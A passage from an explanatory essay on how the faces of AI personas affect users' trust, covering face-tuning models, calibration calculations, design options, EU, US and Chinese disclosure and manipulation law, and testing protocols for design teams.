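where b is a list of weights, and b·w means multiplying each number in w by its weight and adding up the results. To raise the predicted rating by t points with the smallest possible change to w, the tool replaces w with

w′ = w + (t / ‖b‖²) b

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A negative t makes the face look less trustworthy.

The weights absorb everything that the raters happened to associate with trust. In Peterson and colleagues' data, the mostly white participants found a face more familiar the bigger its smile and the whiter its complexion. If raters also trust lighter faces more, a tool that raises trust will lighten skin as well. A designer can prevent this by fitting a second model, with weights c, that predicts skin tone, and then removing the overlap:

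b′ = b − (b·c / ‖c‖²) c

Moving a face along b′ leaves its predicted skin tone unchanged, but this correction works only for attributes that someone has measured. Uddenberg also stresses that the models capture what Americans in general think a trustworthy person looks like, so a face tuned with them may not have the same effect in Lagos or Seoul.

The researchers were exploring commercial uses, such as helping advertising agencies or wedding photographers pick pictures that make the right impression. The method could also be used to pick among AI-generated faces.

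A company can also end up with a very trustworthy-looking face without anyone asking for one. Suppose a team tries 20 faces on its users and keeps the one that brings most of them back. If trust ratings vary among the faces with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and correlate at 0.3 with how well each face retains users, the winner will on average score

0.3 × 0.6 × 1.87 ≈ 0.34 points

above the typical candidate. The 1.87 is how many standard deviations the best of 20 random draws lies above the average. The correlation is an assumption, and the calculation supposes that the team measures retention accurately. Still, a modest link between looking trustworthy and keeping users would be enough to reproduce the whole StyleGAN2 gap.

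### Matching the face to the system's reliability

One answer is that a system should look only as trustworthy as it is. This would support calibrated trust, in which people rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants. The European Commission (2026) says its disclosure rules should also help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust", but the rules aim to do this by telling people that they are dealing with an AI, not by regulating how its face looks.

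A simple calculation shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose users reject 10 per cent of a system's right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, and a more trustworthy face leads them to accept the same small fraction of the rejected answers in each group. The table shows how many extra right answers users would accept for each extra wrong one.

| Share of answers that are right | Extra right answers accepted per extra wrong answer |
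|---|---|
| 99% | 19.8 |
| 97% | 6.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.3 |

Even when 90 per cent of a system's answers are right, extra trust leads users to accept fewer than two more right answers for every extra wrong one, because they were already accepting most of the right ones. At 80 per cent, it leads them to accept more extra wrong answers than right ones. That trade-off may still be worthwhile for a question about opening hours, where a mistake does little harm. For a question about drug interactions, it almost certainly isn't, unless the system is nearly always right.

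The figures also depend on how well users can tell right answers from wrong ones. If users rejected both equally often, a face that raised their trust in a system that was right 90 per cent of the time would lead them to accept nine more right answers for each extra wrong one. People who judge answers well benefit less from such a face, because most of the answers they reject are wrong.

A single assistant may belong in several rows of the table because it answers questions about opening hours almost perfectly and questions about medicines much less well. Its reliability also changes whenever the developer updates its model, usually without changing the face. Any fixed look will therefore be wrong for some of the tasks.

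A second weakness of matching is that faces are easy to copy. If the makers of reliable systems adopted trustworthy-looking faces, the makers of unreliable ones could quickly do the same, and the face would no longer help users tell them apart. A matching convention would help only if someone enforced it.

It makes more sense to signal reliability in ways that can vary with the question. An assistant can say how sure it is, show its source, or hand a medical question to a person. A designer could also drop the face and show only text for risky topics. In Van der Biest and colleagues' dot experiment, advisers' faces made no measurable difference when people could check the advice. This suggests that helping users check answers may do more to calibrate their trust than adjusting the face.

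### Keeping the face neutral or visibly artificial

A more cautious answer is to choose a face that makes as little impression as possible, so that designers at least don't influence trust through a bias that has nothing to do with the system's quality. But every face makes some impression, even an expressionless or obviously computer-made one.

An average face is a poor choice for a neutral one. Li and Liu found that trust peaked almost exactly at the average of their men's faces, so a team that chose an average face because it looked bland would be choosing close to the most trusted one available. Neutrality has to be defined by trust ratings instead of facial shape. A face could count as neutral if people like the intended users rate it about as trustworthy as the median photograph of an ordinary person of the same age, gender and race.

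A visibly artificial face, such as a cartoon, avoids some of these problems because nobody will mistake it for a person. It may also be less of a disadvantage than designers fear. In Benadof and colleagues' dental experiment, the realistic avatar's advantage over the cartoonish one disappeared once viewers knew that both were AI-generated. This result is tentative because the experiment used only one avatar of each kind.

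Research on robot design, by contrast, tends to favor faces that look trustworthy. In *Trust in AI Agent*, Yao Song and Yan Luximon reviewed 45 studies to find out which features make a face look trustworthy, and recommended large round eyes, a direct gaze, a short nose, a small chin and an upturned mouth. They reason that social robots give people physical and emotional support, so people must first feel safe with them. This is sensible advice for a robot that deserves trust, but the same features would also make an untrustworthy robot look trustworthy.

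Some of the advice is also shaky. Song and Luximon recommend a face that is wide for its height, although they report that people find such human faces aggressive and untrustworthy. The recommendation seems to come from research on products, where buyers like a dominant look. Other findings they cite depend on the role. Glasses and a beard make a professor look trustworthy, while people distrust a salesman with a full head of hair and no glasses. A designer who follows such findings can make an avatar look professionally qualified as well as friendly, for example by giving it a professor's beard or a doctor's coat, when the software has no such qualification.

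### Allowing a warm face where it helps

In health care or teaching, too little trust can do harm. A patient who ignores instructions after surgery may get an infection, and a nervous pupil may stop asking questions. A warm, trustworthy-looking persona could therefore be acceptable in these settings, provided users know it is an AI.

Whether this is wise depends less on the setting than on whether someone can check the avatar's words in advance. The dental avatars read a fixed script about caring for a wound. A dentist can check every sentence, so nearly all of it will be right, and the top row of the table applies. An avatar that improvises answers to patients' questions belongs further down the table, even in the same clinic, and its warm face is much harder to justify.

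It also matters who benefits from the extra trust. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites the European Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot for people with cognitive disabilities that could exploit their limitations to sell them expensive medical products. A persona used this way might look just as kind as one that helps patients recover.

Warmth is also hard to produce, as the low empathy ratings for Bauermann and Rief's therapist avatar suggest. A clinic might therefore accept the risks of a warm face without getting its benefits.

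Requiring that users know an avatar is an AI protects them less than it might seem. People form an impression of a face before they could read a label, and the AI caption in Long and colleagues' study barely changed how trustworthy the portraits looked. A patient who knows that an avatar is an AI also still doesn't know whether it is right about drug interactions 80 or 99 per cent of the time. Disclosure is worth requiring because people are entitled to know what they are talking to, but designers cannot count on it to cancel out the effect of a face chosen to win trust.

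### Letting users choose

Letting users pick the face takes the decision away from a company that profits from their trust. It also lets people choose differently when they disagree about which faces look trustworthy, as the Japanese and Israeli participants did.

If users can choose an AI persona's face, they will often pick the one they find most appealing, and there is no reason to expect that face to help them spot the AI's errors. People tend to trust strangers who resemble them, and Jaggy and colleagues found that this also holds for voices, so users could end up with personas they find especially hard to doubt. Most people also never change a default, so they would keep the persona the company chose.

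The company could avoid the worst of this by asking each new user to choose from a range of ordinary faces, a stylised face and no face at all, instead of starting everyone with the most persuasive option. It would still have to test how the options affect users' reliance on the persona, because users cannot easily judge how their chosen face affects them.

None of the four positions works alone, but each contributes something. By default, the face should look no more trustworthy or attractive than one in a typical photograph. A team that wants a warmer face should have to show that the warmth leads users to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. That will be fairly easy to show if the system follows a vetted script, but the team may never manage it for an assistant that writes its own answers.

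### What the law requires

In 2022, Nightingale and Farid proposed four safeguards, mainly against fraud, disinformation and sexual imagery. They said developers should ask whether a new technology's benefits outweigh its risks, and those who deploy it should take precautions, such as adding digital watermarks to generated images. Researchers should agree on guidelines for developing and sharing it safely, and large technology companies should consider more carefully how people misuse their services. Watermarks are the most concrete of these proposals, but they mainly help software identify generated images. Lawmakers have since required both watermarks and notices that people can see.

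Article 50 of the AI Act is the European Union's main provision on personas. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Providers of AI systems that converse with people, including avatars, must ensure that users know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI.

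Providers can leave out the notice when the AI's nature is obvious, but the European Commission limits this to cases in which an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. A human profile picture counts against the exception, as does a realistic avatar in a virtual world where children or older people may be unable to tell it from a person. A more convincing face therefore weakens the provider's case for omitting the notice. A cartoon face would help, but probably not enough for a service open to the general public.

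The guidelines also rule out relying solely on weak forms of notice, such as a clause in the terms and conditions, a vague word like "assistant", a mark that only software can read, or a distinctive tone before the system speaks. One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions, for health or financial advice, and for services used by children, older people or others who are more easily misled. The system must also identify itself as an AI whenever someone asks.

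A recorded spokesperson cannot converse, so a different part of Article 50 applies. A business that publishes a deepfake must label it visibly. The Commission counts a video as a deepfake even if the person shown does not exist, as long as such a person plausibly could and the video would falsely appear authentic. An advertisement with a photorealistic invented doctor would probably need a label, while one with a cartoon doctor would not. Private individuals who make deepfakes for purely personal use are exempt. AI-generated output must also carry machine-readable marks, and systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

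Article 5 of the same Act bans manipulative AI and has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban applies only when four conditions are all met. A company must sell, supply or use the AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must substantially distort someone's behaviour, so that the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must be significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, and there must also be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

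Choosing a trustworthy-looking face would rarely meet these conditions. It exploits a cognitive bias, as the Commission says manipulative techniques do, and the ban can apply even if the company intended no harm. But the distortion must go well beyond lawful persuasion, and a face that moves investments by a few pounds in a hundred has only a minor influence. A trustworthy-looking avatar that talks older people into fraudulent investments would fall under the ban, though, since the Commission lists scams aimed at older people as an example. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 are not binding, so courts may interpret the ban differently.

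The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, adding prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material to Article 5. The prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Neither concerns how trustworthy a persona looks.

New York State requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" in their advertisements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), the term means a digital figure that a company creates or alters with generative AI or another algorithm to give the impression of a human performer, and that viewers would not recognise as any real person. This definition fits the invented faces in the trust studies better than most deepfake laws do, since those usually protect real people from imitation. The fine is $1,000 for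 the first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026).

*New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* (Neumann, 2026) reports that the law took effect on 9 June 2026, that it covers any advertisement distributed in the state, and that several provisions remain open to interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether a still portrait counts as a performance. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*, written soon after the law took effect, describes New York as the only state with such a rule and mentions a similar bill in California.

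Separate laws in New York and California cover companion bots, whatever face the bot has. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice that the bot is not human whenever a reasonable person could mistake it for one. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the companion is an AI.

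China goes further in regulating the relationship between user and persona. Its interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) explains that they cover services that simulate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional care. The measures exclude customer service, teaching and work assistants unless these involve such interaction. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind them with pop-ups or similar notices if they show signs of dependence. Providers may not aim to addict users or replace human company.

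According to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026), the measures also forbid flattering users excessively, encouraging emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, and emotionally manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. The ban on manipulation covers decisions that damage a user's lawful rights and interests and, unlike Europe's Article 5, does not mention significant harm. A warm face could count as part of the manipulation, though the wording seems aimed mainly at what the companion says and does.

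A second set of Chinese rules, a draft of 3 April 2026, would cover "digital virtual humans", meaning on-screen figures that imitate human appearance and behaviour. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, the draft would require a prominent sign with the words "digital human" to stay in the area where the figure appears for as long as the service runs. Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) adds that the draft would bar digital humans from offering virtual intimate relationships to minors.

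Chen (2026) writes in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* that the draft would also forbid companies to model a figure on a real person's face or voice without consent. Chen was still calling for the measures to take effect soon in that August article, and no final version seems to have followed.

These rules cover whose likeness a company may copy, whether people know they are dealing with an AI, and how far a persona may manipulate its users. None of them limits how trustworthy a lawful, labelled face may look.

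### What companies require of themselves

Companies' own policies have a similar gap. The avatar makers Synthesia and HeyGen require a real person's consent before a customer can make an avatar of that person. This protects the person copied, but it doesn't help viewers of an invented avatar, which has no real person behind it to ask for consent.

AI developers focus on disclosure. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires businesses that build customer-facing chatbots on its models to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets a business give the model another name and personality, but the model must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A business could follow both rules and still give its chatbot a face designed to look as trustworthy as possible.

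### Constraints for a design team

Neither law nor company policy settles how the face should look, so it is up to the people who build the persona. They can use a few tests to decide, which cost little compared with launching a product.

A team should test several candidate faces against a plain baseline. Several are necessary because one face can have peculiarities that swamp everything else. The baseline should include the system with no face at all, since participants in the peer-support study trusted the voice alone slightly more than the virtual human. It should also include a face with a middling trust score. If individual ratings vary by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, detecting a difference of 0.34 points between two faces takes about 230 raters for each face:

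2 × (1.3 × 2.8 / 0.34)² ≈ 230

The 2.8 is the usual multiplier for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 per cent significance level. With 30 raters per face, finding no difference is very weak evidence that none exists.

Ratings can only help shorten the list of candidate faces, because the outcome that matters is which answers people accept. Each participant should get a mixture of right answers and planted wrong ones on harmless topics, and learn afterwards which were wrong. Suppose people accept 85 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones with the plain baseline, but 90 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones with the new face. Satisfaction and use would probably rise, but people would be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the gap between the two acceptance rates, which would fall from 45 points to 40.

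To detect a rise from 40 to 45 per cent in the acceptance of wrong answers, the team would need about 1,500 judgments of wrong answers for each face if the judgments were independent. Judgments by one person tend to be alike, so it would need more. If each participant judges ten wrong answers and the answers correlate at 0.1 within a person, about 290 participants per face would be enough. The face that does best on this test may not be the one people like most, so the team should decide which measure will determine its choice before it sees the results.

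The European Commission exempts testing from its disclosure rules before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A European team can therefore compare unlabelled faces among volunteers in a laboratory, but if it tests them on customers, those customers must know that they are talking to an AI.

An average over all users can hide large differences between groups. For instance, only women favoured the male avatar in the second dental experiment, and the effect of averageness in Ivory and Nightingale's data depended on the race of the face. The team should repeat the reliance test in each group of people who will use the system, with personas of more than one race and gender. With about 70 people in each group, each judging ten wrong answers, the team could estimate the acceptance rate to within roughly five percentage points.

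If the face that works best in one group misleads another, the team should not respond by showing each user a matching face. Song and Luximon list "consistent ethnicity" among the features that make a robot look trustworthy, apparently meaning the same ethnicity as the user. A company that matched faces this way would have to record or guess each user's ethnicity in order to make its system harder to doubt.

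Unless designers intervene, an AI persona will tend to look like a young, attractive woman. Image generators produce attractive faces even when the prompt doesn't request them, and preference training can make those faces younger and more often female. Raters also tend to find women's faces more trustworthy, so a team that picks the top-rated face will usually pick a woman's. A company that gives every AI helper such a face also repeats the old stereotype that women should serve others.

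To resist this, a team can fix the persona's age and gender before generating any faces, or draw them at random from the adult population. It can then discard faces that raters find much more attractive than those in ordinary photographs. People may enjoy looking at attractive faces, and a team might reasonably give that some weight. But such a face can disadvantage people who never chose it, as happened to the real applicants in the hiring experiment.

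An AI label, such as "AI-generated character", should stay on screen beside the face throughout the conversation. This is more than the Commission expects for most systems and close to what the Chinese draft would require. Labels seem to lower trust only slightly when people are not comparing labelled faces with unlabelled ones. The Commission warns that people stop paying attention to notices they see too often, so a small permanent label and a spoken reminder at important moments, such as before medical or financial advice, will probably work better than frequent pop-ups.

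The team should repeat the reliance test whenever the underlying model changes. An update could make the assistant better at chat but worse at arithmetic. The face would be as persuasive as before, so it may fail the test even if it passed with the old model.
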